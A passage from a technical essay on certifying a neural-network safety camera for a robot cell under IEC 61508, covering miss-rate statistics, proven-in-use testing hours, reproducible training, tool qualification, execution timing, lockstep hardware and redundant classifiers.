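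where $t_{n-1}$ and $\chi^2_{n-1}$ are the matching quantiles of the t and chi-squared distributions. (Their printed formulas have the signs for the two means reversed, which would make the system look better than it is. The accompanying text has them the right way round.) With $\gamma = 0.0125$, the mean rises to 0.23 and the spread to 1.19, and $\alpha$ becomes about 1%, seven times the first figure.

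For SIL 1 in low demand mode, the probability of failure on demand must stay below 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model, and split the model's share according to

$$0.05 = \alpha + 2\gamma,$$

for instance with $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.0125$. The term $2\gamma$ covers the chance that either of the two bounds is wrong. It is a different kind of probability from $\alpha$, since it describes how unsure the engineers are and not how often the camera fails. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that adding the two requires a Bayesian interpretation and a suitable prior. The simple camera passes, with $0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035$.

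SIL 2 is much harder to reach. The model's share falls to 0.005, and the smaller $\gamma$ also loosens the bounds. With the same 100 images, the threshold would have to rise to about 3.9, and the camera would then raise a false alarm on roughly one in eight empty images.

The weak point is the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 1% of the people who enter are crouching, and the network gives them the same scores as an empty zone. The true miss rate at a threshold of 3 is then about 1.1%, slightly more than the supposedly unfavourable 1%. A sample of 100 people would include nobody crouching about 37% of the time, so the developers might never notice. At SIL 4, where the same split allows one miss in 40,000, a sample of this size would provide almost no direct evidence about misses, and the assumed shape of the curve would determine the result.

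Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. They conclude that an assessor always needs an in-depth analysis of the model, and that restricting the types of model would help. They also pose a research challenge in which points in a plane belong to two classes and nothing is known about how the data arose. They ask what assumptions would allow a safety argument that a standard would accept, and how anyone could check those assumptions. This problem has two dimensions, compared with 307,200 for the camera's images. If it has no solution, they see no place in safety applications for at least some classes of AI.

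### The camera's miss rate and the SIL bands

Suppose the camera misses 0.5% of the people who enter the danger zone. That is within the SIL 2 band for low demand (0.1% to 1%), but whether the supplier may use this band depends on the factory. A function with a failure probability of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event is 200 times rarer than the demand (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). If someone bypasses the robot's locked gate once in two years, the camera would fail to stop the arm about once in 400 years.

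With ten entries an hour, the function is in high demand mode and the hourly limits apply:

$$10 \text{ entries per hour} \times 0.005 = 0.05 \text{ dangerous misses per hour}.$$

That is one every 20 hours, or 5,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling of $10^{-5}$ per hour. To stay below that ceiling, the camera could miss at most one entry in a million, or one in ten million for SIL 2. The hardware in the earlier calculation used $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ of the SIL 2 budget of $10^{-6}$ per hour. The remainder allows the classifier about one miss in 29 million entries.

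An error rate of half a percent is the favourable end of the range that Doran reported in 2022 for industrial classifiers. There does not seem to be a newer figure for industry as a whole, and results vary widely with the task. Even if today's best network missed only one entry in 10,000, the camera would still be 100 times over the SIL 1 ceiling. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a safety case with a misperception rate of 23% in a driving situation that arises every 500 m. At 40 km/h this situation arises 80 times an hour, which gives about 18 hazardous misperceptions an hour. The calculation makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that each one leads to a crash, but it also leaves out two groups of data that the system is not supposed to handle. The figure comes from a research prototype rather than a product, but it does not suggest that perception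 is close to the SIL bands.

The low demand comparison is also disputed on technical grounds. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard defines the average probability of failure on demand as unavailability, the share of time in which a system is unable to act. A camera that is running but gives the wrong answer is still available, so its unavailability could be zero even if it misses half the people it should detect. This follows from the definition, but it is a poor reason to ignore the misses, and a note in the standard requires engineers to count failures that occur only on demand. The hourly measure avoids this problem if the misses occur at a constant average rate.

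### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

If the true miss rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent entries without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, testers need enough entries that a camera at the limit would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a limit of 1%, the test requires 299 entries without a miss, which a team could stage in a day. But a camera with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

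For an hourly rate $\lambda$, the condition is $e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05$, so $T$ must be about $3/\lambda$ hours. A claim of less than $10^{-5}$ per hour therefore needs about 300,000 hours, and SIL 2 needs ten times as many. One camera would take 34 years to accumulate 300,000 hours, and a hundred cameras would take four months. At ten entries an hour, that time would include three million entries, which testers would need almost a year to stage at one every ten seconds, day and night.

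A single miss does not have to end the test. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by a chip maker's engineer, uses the general formula for $f$ observed failures,

$$T = \frac{\chi^2_{0.95}(2f+2)}{2\lambda},$$

which extends the 300,000 hours to about 474,000 with one failure and 630,000 with two. Some engineers reject this for systematic failures and say that developers should fix the cause and restart the count.

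IEC 61508 already lets suppliers use failure-free hours to claim that an existing product is "proven in use", which replaces evidence of compliant development with a record of operation. The informative Annex D of Part 7 lists the hours required for software. Braband and Schäbe quote $3 \times 10^6$ hours for SIL 1 and $3 \times 10^8$ for SIL 4. These figures are inconsistent because they differ by a factor of 100, while the failure-rate limits for the two levels differ by a factor of 1,000.

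The discrepancy probably comes from mixing two conventions. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) starts from the upper limit of each band, which is the worst rate the level permits. According to Analog Devices, Annex D starts from the lower limit and requires 30 million hours for SIL 2. The same arithmetic gives the other values in that column.

| SIL | Hours from the upper limit (Ladkin) | Hours from the lower limit (Annex D) | Braband and Schäbe |
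|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 \times 10^5$ | $3 \times 10^6$ | $3 \times 10^6$ |
| 2 | $3 \times 10^6$ | $3 \times 10^7$ | |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^7$ | $3 \times 10^8$ | |
| 4 | $3 \times 10^8$ | $3 \times 10^9$ | $3 \times 10^8$ |

Schäbe and Braband's earlier paper, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), used 300,000 hours for SIL 1. One reason for the stricter column, according to Analog Devices, is that the software is only one part of the safety function, so it should perhaps get only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. The camera's supplier would need 3 million or 30 million hours for SIL 2, depending on which convention the assessor accepts.

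Other rules call for much less operating time. Schäbe and Braband quote a European railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with a safety analysis and detailed records. A million hours without a failure supports only a claim that the failure rate is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, so most of the confidence in a SIL 3 or SIL 4 claim has to come from the safety analysis.

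Ladkin requires perfect failure detection, so the operating hours count only if every failure would have been noticed. This is hard to achieve with a factory camera. If the network misses a worker while the arm is at the other end of its reach, no accident follows and nobody reports the miss. Ten years without an accident could therefore still include misses. To detect them, the supplier would need a second source of information, such as a light barrier that logs every entry.

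### Whether the errors are random or systematic

A network with fixed weights that misses a person in a photograph will miss them every time it processes that photograph, so the error looks systematic. This conflicts with the wording of Braband and Schäbe, who attribute the failures to "random behavior of the software itself".

Their earlier paper gives a better explanation, which is that the software is deterministic but its inputs arrive at random. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents. One of its faults took effect only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been in the program from the start, but the failures would have looked random to anyone in the clinic.

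Schäbe and Braband support this with a limit theorem. Let a program have many faults, and let inputs trigger fault $i$ once every $a_i$ hours on average. If each fault is rare, the faults are independent of one another and conditions stay the same, the failures together approach a Poisson process, in which they occur at a constant average rate

$$\lambda = \sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}.$$

If the camera fails on 50 combinations of posture, clothing and light, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours, it misses someone about once in 200 hours. The theorem does not apply if one fault dominates. For example, if the network never recognises a cleaner who comes every Friday at four, it misses someone at that time every week.

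A classifier's errors can have a rate and still be systematic, because the standard classifies failures by cause. Assigning part of the random-failure budget to a neural network therefore changes how the standard counts failures, even if the statistics are sound. This matters to an assessor because, as Lundteigen explains, a SIL also sets how much effort developers must put into architecture, software, procedures and tools, and the failure measures do not cover every type of failure. A low miss rate would not replace that work unless the supplier could make a proven-in-use claim.

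Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, observe that IEC 61508 never requires a demonstration of software reliability, although software necessarily inherits a reliability requirement from its safety function. They think such demonstrations should be routine. At 0.05 misses an hour, the camera fails that inherited requirement whether its errors are classed as random or systematic. The classification would be decisive only for a network with a miss rate several thousand times lower.

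### Images and entries that are not independent

The formulas for failure-free testing assume independent trials. Part of this assumption is that the output depends only on the current input, not on what the program did before. Ladkin requires this, and he expects objections that little safety software literally satisfies it. A classifier with fixed weights does satisfy it, because it processes each image separately.

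The supplier has to count misses per entry, not per image, because misses in successive images aren't independent. If the network doesn't recognise someone crouching behind a panel in one image, it probably won't in the next. Assuming independence would make the camera seem practically perfect. A person who is in view for two seconds appears in 20 images if the camera takes ten a second, and if the network had an independent 0.5% chance of missing the person in each image, it would miss them in all 20 with a probability of about $10^{-46}$.

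Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for grouped data. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and observations within a group have a correlation $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 10,000 images from 500 entries are worth about 550. Entries can resemble each other too. If ten workers in the same overalls make 300 entries each, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 entries to about 97, which is too few to support a miss rate below 1%. The remedy is to recruit more people, with different builds and clothes, and not to film the same ones for longer.

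### Whether test conditions match the factory

Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the test record. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. If that input never occurs in the test record but occasionally occurs in the new plant, the software will occasionally fail there, and no one could have predicted this from the record.

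Schäbe and Braband give the example of the rocket Ariane 5, which reused a subsystem from Ariane 4. The subsystem had a good record, but Ariane 4 flew a different trajectory. On Ariane 5's first flight in 1996, the greater horizontal acceleration produced a number that the old software could not convert, and both the main and back-up computers crashed.

A factory can change the camera's conditions without touching the camera. Let $q_k$ be the share of entries of type $k$ and $p_k$ the miss rate for that type. The overall miss rate is

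$$p = \sum_k q_k\, p_k.$$

Suppose the network misses 0.1% of upright people and 20% of crouching ones. If 1% of entries involve crouching, the overall miss rate is 0.3%. If someone then moves a parts bin to the floor, so that 10% of entries involve crouching, the rate rises to 2.1%. In low demand mode, the camera would have dropped from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1, even though its weights and test report had not changed. An attacker can raise the rate further by deliberately choosing inputs the network misses.

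As a partial answer, the supplier can measure each $p_k$ separately and let each factory insert its own shares into the formula. Research on perception has moved in this direction. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes reliability metrics for classifiers that build on operational profiles, which state how often each kind of input occurs in use. It notes that these methods start from the component, whereas a safety engineer starts from what the whole system needs. *CUBICS* (2026) also deals with estimating the performance of learned components by situation. None of this helps with a type of entry that nobody has listed, since it has neither a share nor a measured rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) calls for tests on inputs outside the training distribution, which may reveal some unlisted types, but testers still have to think of the inputs.

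### Retraining

Schäbe and Braband write that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. The old version's failure-free hours no longer apply. This is harsh for ordinary software, where a fix may change three lines, but it seems right for a retrained network. A supplier with 1,000 cameras in continuous service would need 125 days to collect the 3 million hours for SIL 2, so a supplier who retrains every three months would never reach that total.

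Because the network's label depends only on the image, the supplier can store the images from every entry and run them through a new version before releasing it. A valve manufacturer doesn't have this option. At ten entries an hour each, 1,000 cameras record three million entries in less than two weeks. Each release needs a fresh set, as with staged test images, and someone has to determine which images contain a person, including the people the old network missed.

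## Reproducible training, qualified tools and correct execution

Every release of the camera's network depends on a chain of software and hardware, and a fault in that chain can spoil the network even if the photographs are good. Doran divides this chain into three environments. The data set environment delivers labelled images, the modelling environment uses them to produce a file of weights, and the target environment is the computer in the camera that runs the network.

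In the data set environment, integrity requires suitable images, correct labels and protection against tampering. Doran expects that many industrial firms will have to generate their images artificially. If a program draws the pictures of crouching workers, a mistake in that program affects the network just as a wrong label would. In 2022 he knew of no public data set with even primitive protection against manipulation. Signatures can provide some protection, but the supplier also has to freeze the set, because repeating a training run requires the same images, labels and division into training and validation data.

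### Two training runs on the same digits

Doran checked whether the modelling environment gives the same result twice. He used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and an example program from the chip maker Xilinx. The program picks training and validation images at random and shuffles the training images before every epoch, which is one pass through all of them. He trained a network on each of two similar platforms for 1,000 epochs, then ran the whole collection through both networks. Their recognition rates were similar, but they made different numbers of errors, and on different digits.

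Doran compares only one pair of runs, includes images that the networks had seen in training, and gives no accuracy figures. The random split, the order of the images and the platform could differ between the runs, so the results don't show how much each contributed. He also notes that one common error involves a digit that could be a four or a nine, depending on who labels it.

A safety assessor needs more than equal accuracy, because two equally accurate networks can miss different people. Suppose two versions of the camera's network each miss 50 of the same 10,000 test entries, with 30 misses in common. Both have a miss rate of 0.5%, but the new version misses 20 people whom the old one detected. If the supplier had added photographs between the two runs, nobody could tell which changes came from the photographs and which from the shuffling of the training data. An accident investigator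 would want to know whether the images, the training program or a hardware fault had caused a miss, and a supplier unable to recreate the network could not easily rule out any of them.

The test results apply to the camera's file of weights however the supplier produced it. But testing alone supports a SIL 2 claim only after millions of failure-free hours, so most suppliers will also need the assessor to trust how they made the file.

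### What seeds and deterministic kernels repair

A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same split, shuffling and initial weights, so fixing it would remove both randomisations that Doran describes, at least on one machine. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip maker's training software, describes fixing the seed as adding little overhead. It treats bitwise determinism, where repeated runs give results that match in every bit, as a separate goal.

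The bits can differ because a computer rounds after each addition. In the 16-bit format described earlier, neighbouring numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. With $\oplus$ for addition followed by rounding,

$$(2048 \oplus 1) \oplus 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 \oplus (1 \oplus 1) = 2050.$$

Programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) are called kernels. The GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial sums, and some kernels combine them in whatever order the lanes finish. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *CertiSum* that training software may time several kernels to choose between them, so two runs may use different kernels. A deterministic mode fixes these choices, but it can make training noticeably slower.

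This works on one machine, but another type of processor may still give different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list the reasons in *OPEN-1B*. Processors add numbers in different orders. Some calculate $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two, and some replace extremely small numbers with zero. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a GPU and a CPU. Their library, introduced in *Verde* (2025), handles each of these operations the same way on all hardware. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, regardless of how many parallel lanes share the work.

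Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters this way and published its state every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and check that every bit matches. Rhyner and colleagues report that training this way takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as usual. Their own method is faster because it makes most sums exact instead of fixing their order. If no partial sum needs more than the 24 bits available, nothing is rounded and the order makes no difference. A quick check finds the sums that meet this condition, and the program recalculates the others exactly. Over 200 training steps, an AMD and an NVIDIA processor produced identical bits. On the AMD processor, their method took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than usual for the larger inputs tested. However, it is only for four-bit numbers, and both projects concern language models.

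For image networks, Rhyner and colleagues cite the EasyScale system. It usually adds less than 1% to training time, but it adds 236% when the results have to match across different types of GPU. Even the slowest of these methods may be practical for the camera, whose network is far smaller than a language model. With that method, a ten-hour training run would take about three days.

Reproducible training has limits that more computing power does not remove. A fixed seed yields one of many possible networks, and there is no reason to think it is a particularly good one. If the supplier tries 20 seeds and keeps the network with the best test score, that choice is fitted to the test images. Reporting how much the errors vary across all 20 would be more informative. Adding photographs also changes the shuffling, so some of the difference between two releases will be due to chance even with the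 same seed. If someone has poisoned the data set, repeating the training reproduces the poisoned network exactly.

However, a replay can reveal interference with the training program. Doran mentions attacks that alter the gradients or the loss function during training. Weights from such a run would not match those from a replay on a clean machine.

### The classes of support tool

IEC 61508-3 defines three classes of tools that developers use before a product goes into service. The definitions and general examples in the table come from a presentation titled *IEC 61508* by the certification company UL (EL-Sayed, 2024). The camera examples are illustrations.

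| Class | What a fault in the tool can do | General example | For the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Text editor | Editor for the labelling instructions |
| T2 | Hide a defect, but not create one | Static analysis tool | Script that counts missed people in the test set |
| T3 | Put a defect into the executable code | Optimising compiler | Training framework |

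The definition of T3 covers training tools, although it does not mention training. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel, 2014) quotes it as covering tools whose output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to "the executable code (including data)" of the safety system. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow produces weights, which are data, so it belongs in T3. The program that draws artificial images probably does too, because its output contributes indirectly.

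Doran compares the modelling environment to model-based design, where engineers draw a control diagram and a tool generates the code. Industry has experience qualifying such generators. The comparison is helpful but limited, because an engineer can check generated code against the diagram but has no comparable way to check a single weight.

According to EL-Sayed, the supplier must justify the choice of a T3 tool and have evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. The supplier must also document the tool's validation, take measures against faults it might introduce, and record its version with the product. Each new version must be requalified. EL-Sayed criticises the current edition because these requirements do not become stricter as the SIL rises and because it requires no risk analysis of the tools.

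Much of this is feasible for a training framework, since its routines have exact mathematical definitions. A tester can check back-propagation, for example, by changing one weight by a small amount $h$ in each direction and comparing the calculated gradient with

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}.$$

Conformity to this specification means that the framework reduces the loss as it should. The specification contains nothing about people in danger zones.

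### How far a supplier can detect a tool's errors

The draft third edition would make the effort of qualifying a tool depend on risk. In EL-Sayed's account, a tool that generates part of a safety function is in the highest impact class. The supplier then looks up the level of confidence the tool needs, from 1 to 4, based on where its errors would show up.

| Functional safety impact | Errors detected in the tool's own input or output | Errors detected in data derived from them | Neither |
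|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If impact 2 corresponds to SIL 2, as seems likely, the camera's training framework falls somewhere in that row. A weights file from a slightly faulty framework looks like any other, so inspection won't detect the error. Testing the trained network is a check on derived data, but a small error may lower the score so little that nobody suspects the framework.

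A bit-for-bit comparison with a second, independently written program would check the output directly. Bendisposto and colleagues describe the same idea for ProB, a tool that checks formal models, which they wanted to bring from T2 to T3. They write that this would require a secondary toolchain in addition to their validation work. The replay by Donaghy and colleagues provides only part of this check because it runs the same library on different hardware. It can reveal a hardware fault or tampering, but a programming mistake in the library would appear in both runs.

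*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes training with both PyTorch and TensorFlow for diversity. Because the two frameworks differ internally, their weights would not normally match, so developers can only compare how the finished networks perform. The evidence for the tool that manages the whole process is its use on thousands of computers, extensive unit tests and a separately developed test suite.

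Such evidence could help considerably at SIL 2. For confidence grade 2, the draft that EL-Sayed presents highly recommends a record of past use but only recommends evidence about how the tool's makers developed it. For grade 3, it highly recommends a specification of the tool and its verification, while the record of use drops to recommended. Popular frameworks have extensive records of use, but most users would notice a crash sooner than a small error in a gradient.

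Determinism makes tool qualification easier, because a tester can compare the tool's output with an exact expected result. But a deterministic tool can still make the same mistake every time, so Doran seems too optimistic in expecting qualification to follow once developers have solved the problem of determinism.

### From the weights file to the camera

Doran contrasts two ways to get a trained network onto the target computer. One uses TensorFlow Lite, which produces a program that needs Linux. Engineers might be able to qualify that program, but in 2022 he considered neither the tool nor Linux qualified. A Linux bug that delays the stop signal would affect the safety function just as a bug in the supplier's own code would.

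Keras, another framework, can export the network's structure and weights to files, which a converter then turns into C code. This code could run without Linux, and static analysis tools can check it for programming errors, though not for errors in the weights. Doran thinks such a converter could be qualified, but Keras would need to be qualified too. The converter is easier to check than the framework, because the supplier can run the same images through the network before and after conversion and compare the scores.

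That comparison should reflect how the camera works. On a GPU, a network's output can shift slightly with the number of images processed together, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A supplier's server may process hundreds at once, while the camera processes them one at a time. An entry whose score is very close to the threshold could therefore get different labels on the two machines. Rewriting the kernels to keep the order of additions fixed reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, so it may be simpler to repeat the final tests on the camera's own computer.

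### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time is the longest time a program can take on given hardware. Someone who walks towards the arm at speed $v$ covers the distance

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{image}} + t_{\text{classify}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

before it stands still. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the next image comes within 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. If classification takes 0.05 seconds, the distance is 0.88 metres. If it occasionally takes 0.3 seconds, the edge of the danger zone has to be 1.28 metres from the arm's reach. With ten images a second, a delay that affects one image in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes.

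On a GPU, the worst case is difficult to determine. The host, an ordinary processor, sends the GPU a kernel and the number of threads it needs, for instance 16 blocks of 32 threads for a loop with 512 passes. One scheduler on the GPU distributes the blocks among compute units, and another in each unit distributes the threads among processing elements. Manufacturers do not fully document these schedulers. Doran writes that programmers can influence little beyond the order in which they submit kernels, unless they get access to more interfaces under a non-disclosure agreement.

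Doran timed 300 runs of a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. The times varied, with an extremely short best case, although the work was the same each time. The measurement does not isolate the GPU's schedulers, because it includes a compiler on the host that translates Python code as the program runs. Doran offers it only as an illustration. Even if all 300 times had been normal, we could conclude only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of runs are slow.

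In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) measured the execution times of a real image classification network. One intended application was monitoring robot work areas. They classified 500 images 100 times each on two Jetson TX1 boards, which are small computers with an NVIDIA GPU. Although the boards were the same type, their execution times had different distributions and different outliers. The team attributed the outliers to scheduling on the host but could not explain the rest of the difference. They also found outliers when running a network on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits.

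Both systems ran Linux, and Doran and colleagues concluded that much of the variation comes from the interface between the host and the accelerator, where the operating system largely determines performance. This is another reason to export the network to code that runs without Linux. Measurements alone can't establish a worst case, however many there are. A simple timer that stops the arm when a label is overdue would at least turn a late label into a false alarm.

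### Tightly and loosely coupled lockstep

A label that arrives on time may still be wrong because the processor miscalculated. Lockstep, in which two processors run the same code, detects many such faults. Doran and Lang (2021), in *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance*, distinguish two forms. In tightly coupled lockstep, the processors run simultaneously or one or two clock cycles apart. A circuit compares all their reads and writes on the bus, which connects them to memory, and detects a difference within a few cycles. The memory needs separate protection, such as error-correcting codes, and the system usually cannot continue with reduced performance.

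In loosely coupled lockstep, each processor has its own clock and memory, and the comparator generally compares only their results. Faults can take longer to detect, and the extra memory costs money. But the designer can use two different processors or programs, and the system may be able to continue in a reduced mode after a fault.

Tightly coupled processors must behave identically in every cycle. Doran and Lang built a demonstrator in which ordinary processor cores join in lockstep for a critical task and separate afterwards. They left out the caches, which hold recently used data. Branch prediction, which predicts the next instruction, also caused differences because it depends on what each core did before.

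A large GPU with undocumented schedulers is a much harder case, and duplicating it is expensive. Doran therefore expects loose coupling to become the norm for neural networks. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) notes that high-performance chips generally lack full redundancy for their GPUs.

The 2021 comparison by Doran and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. Two GPU modules suit loose coupling. The comparator has to wait for the slower module, so every outlier adds to the reaction time, and the host processors also need safeguards because all images and results pass through them. An FPGA suits both loose and tight coupling, since two copies of a network can sit in isolated regions of one chip and might not need a host. However, the team had measured only one copy and was still building the tightly coupled version.

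*Safe-NEureka* (2026) applies the tight form to a neural-network accelerator for satellites. The accelerator can run either at full performance or in a redundant mode, where two sets of arithmetic circuits receive the same inputs and work one cycle apart. A brief disturbance that hits both sets then affects different steps of the calculation, so comparing their outputs is more likely to reveal it.

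With loose coupling, the designer also has to decide how closely two results must agree. Two identical modules with deterministic kernels should agree to the last bit, so any difference indicates a fault. Two different processors may add numbers in different orders, in which case the comparator needs a tolerance. Rhyner and colleagues warn, in connection with testing kernels, that tolerances could let many incorrect programs pass. The safety island paper treats tolerances as less of a problem, because networks don't generally need bit-level precision, and suggests checking a large accelerator with a cheaper, less precise one that detects only large deviations. For the camera, this is reasonable if the tolerance is much smaller than the score's distance from the threshold, but even a tiny deviation can change the label when the score is very near the threshold.

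### A SIL for the hardware

These measures count in the hardware calculation for the safety function. If a computer has dangerous failures at a rate $\lambda_D$, and the comparison detects a share $c$ of them and stops the arm in time, the rate of undetected ones is

$$\lambda_{DU} = (1 - c)\,\lambda_D.$$

If there are $3 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour and 90% are detected, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour remain undetected, which is the figure for the computer in the earlier SIL 2 example.

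BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of Part 1 for comment. The draft allows a SIL to apply to hardware regardless of the class of AI software it runs. The camera's computer could therefore be suitable for a SIL 2 function even if the assessor puts its network in Class III.

None of the checks described here detects unsuitable weights if the calculation is correct. If a network misses crouching people, repeating its training exactly produces the same weights, both processors calculate the same score, and the incorrect label "clear" arrives on time.

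## Redundant classifiers and supervising functions

A classifier that misses 0.5% of the people who enter the danger zone fails thousands of times more often than a high demand SIL allows, and running the same weights on two processors in lockstep only repeats each miss. Designers can try to meet the SIL by adding a second, different classifier and stopping the arm if either one reports a person, or by surrounding the classifier with a conventional safety function that prevents injury even when the label is wrong.

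### Two classifiers and a voter

A voter is simple logic that combines several results. In the robot cell, it would let the arm move only if both classifiers output "clear", so the safety function fails only if both miss the same person. If each misses 0.5% of entries and the misses are independent, the probability of a joint miss is

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025 = 0.0025\%.$$

Now suppose a tenth of each classifier's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a posture absent from both training sets. With $\beta$ for this shared fraction and $p$ for the miss rate of each classifier, the result is

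$$P = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2 = 0.0005 + 0.00002 \approx 0.05\%.$$

This is about 20 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared misses. The table repeats the calculation for other shared fractions, again assuming ten entries an hour.

| Misses in common | Joint miss rate | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025% | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1% | 0.0075% | $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
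| 10% | 0.052% | $5.2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 50% | 0.25% | $2.5 \times 10^{-2}$ |

Two fully independent classifiers would still have a failure rate 25 times the SIL 1 ceiling of $10^{-5}$ per hour. A third independent classifier would bring the rate down to about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. But if a tenth of the misses are common to all the classifiers, the joint miss rate stays at 0.05% or more no matter how many the designer adds. The extra classifiers also add false alarms, because any one of them can stop the arm.

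Two networks can have misses in common even if different teams trained them on different photographs, because some people are harder to recognise than others. The network in the earlier example missed 0.1% of upright people, 20% of crouching ones (1% of entries) and 0.3% overall. Suppose a second network has the same rates and, within each type of entry, its misses are independent of the first network's. The joint miss rate is then

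$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k^2 = 0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.04\%,$$

whereas squaring the overall rate would give 0.0009%, about 45 times less. The second channel therefore needs to be good at what the first finds hard. A thermal camera might do more for crouching people than another network that looks at the same picture.

### Experiments with pairs of digit classifiers

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured how many errors two networks have in common. They trained five small networks, which store their numbers in only one or two bits, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested them on 10,000 others. Two of the networks were fully connected, meaning every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The other three were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across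 the whole image. Doran and Reif did not pair identical networks, which would always agree unless the hardware failed.

The voter accepted a digit only if both networks output it, and otherwise returned "undecided". All figures in the table are percentages of the test images.

| Pair | Errors of each network alone | Same wrong digit from both | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60 and 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.73 |
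| Convolutional, first and second | 0.42 and 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional, first and third | 0.42 and 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional, second and third | 0.49 and 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| One of each type (six pairs) | 1.51–1.60 and 0.39–0.49 | 0.17–0.25 | 1.44–1.58 |

The first two convolutional networks agreed on a wrong digit in 21 of the 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.2 images. The voter caught between 36% and 50% of the errors made by the better network in each convolutional pair. With a similar overlap, a second network would roughly halve the danger-zone camera's miss rate, whereas independent errors would reduce it by a factor of 200.

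A fully connected network makes three to four times as many errors as a convolutional one, but it worked about as well as the second classifier in a pair, apparently because its errors fall on different digits. However, it left many more images undecided, which would cause unnecessary stops in the robot cell. The pairs' error counts differ by only a few images, too few to show which kind of diversity works best.

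The problem may be worse for the camera than the MNIST results suggest. With ten digits, two networks can make different errors, and the voter can detect the disagreement. The camera has only two labels, so two networks that both miss a person always agree.

Doran and Reif also tried adding the two networks' scores and choosing the digit with the highest total. This misclassified 0.34% to 0.37% of the images, slightly fewer than the best single network but more than the agreement vote, because adding scores never returns "undecided". In another experiment, they trained two copies of a network on separate halves of the training data and added their scores. The combination was right on 99.50% to 99.57% of the images, compared with 99.51% to 99.61% for one network trained on all the data. Doran and Reif nevertheless consider the result promising.

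Another form of diversity, which needs no second network, is to show the same network a second version of the image. One network misread 11 images of the digit 8. When Doran and Reif rotated these images in steps of one degree, the network recognised each of them at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. The network still recognised most of the eights it had originally read correctly after a rotation of 10 degrees either way, so a label that changes under a slight rotation could serve as a warning. However, Doran and Reif knew that the images showed eights. A voter in service has no way to determine which angle gives the correct label, so it could only return "undecided".

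Doran and Reif describe their success as limited. Engineers normally use redundancy with units whose behaviour they understand, such as temperature sensors, but they don't understand a trained network in that way.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how much redundancy a camera system would need on an unstaffed freight train running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They took $10^{-7}$ per hour as the tolerable rate (corresponding to SIL 3) because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

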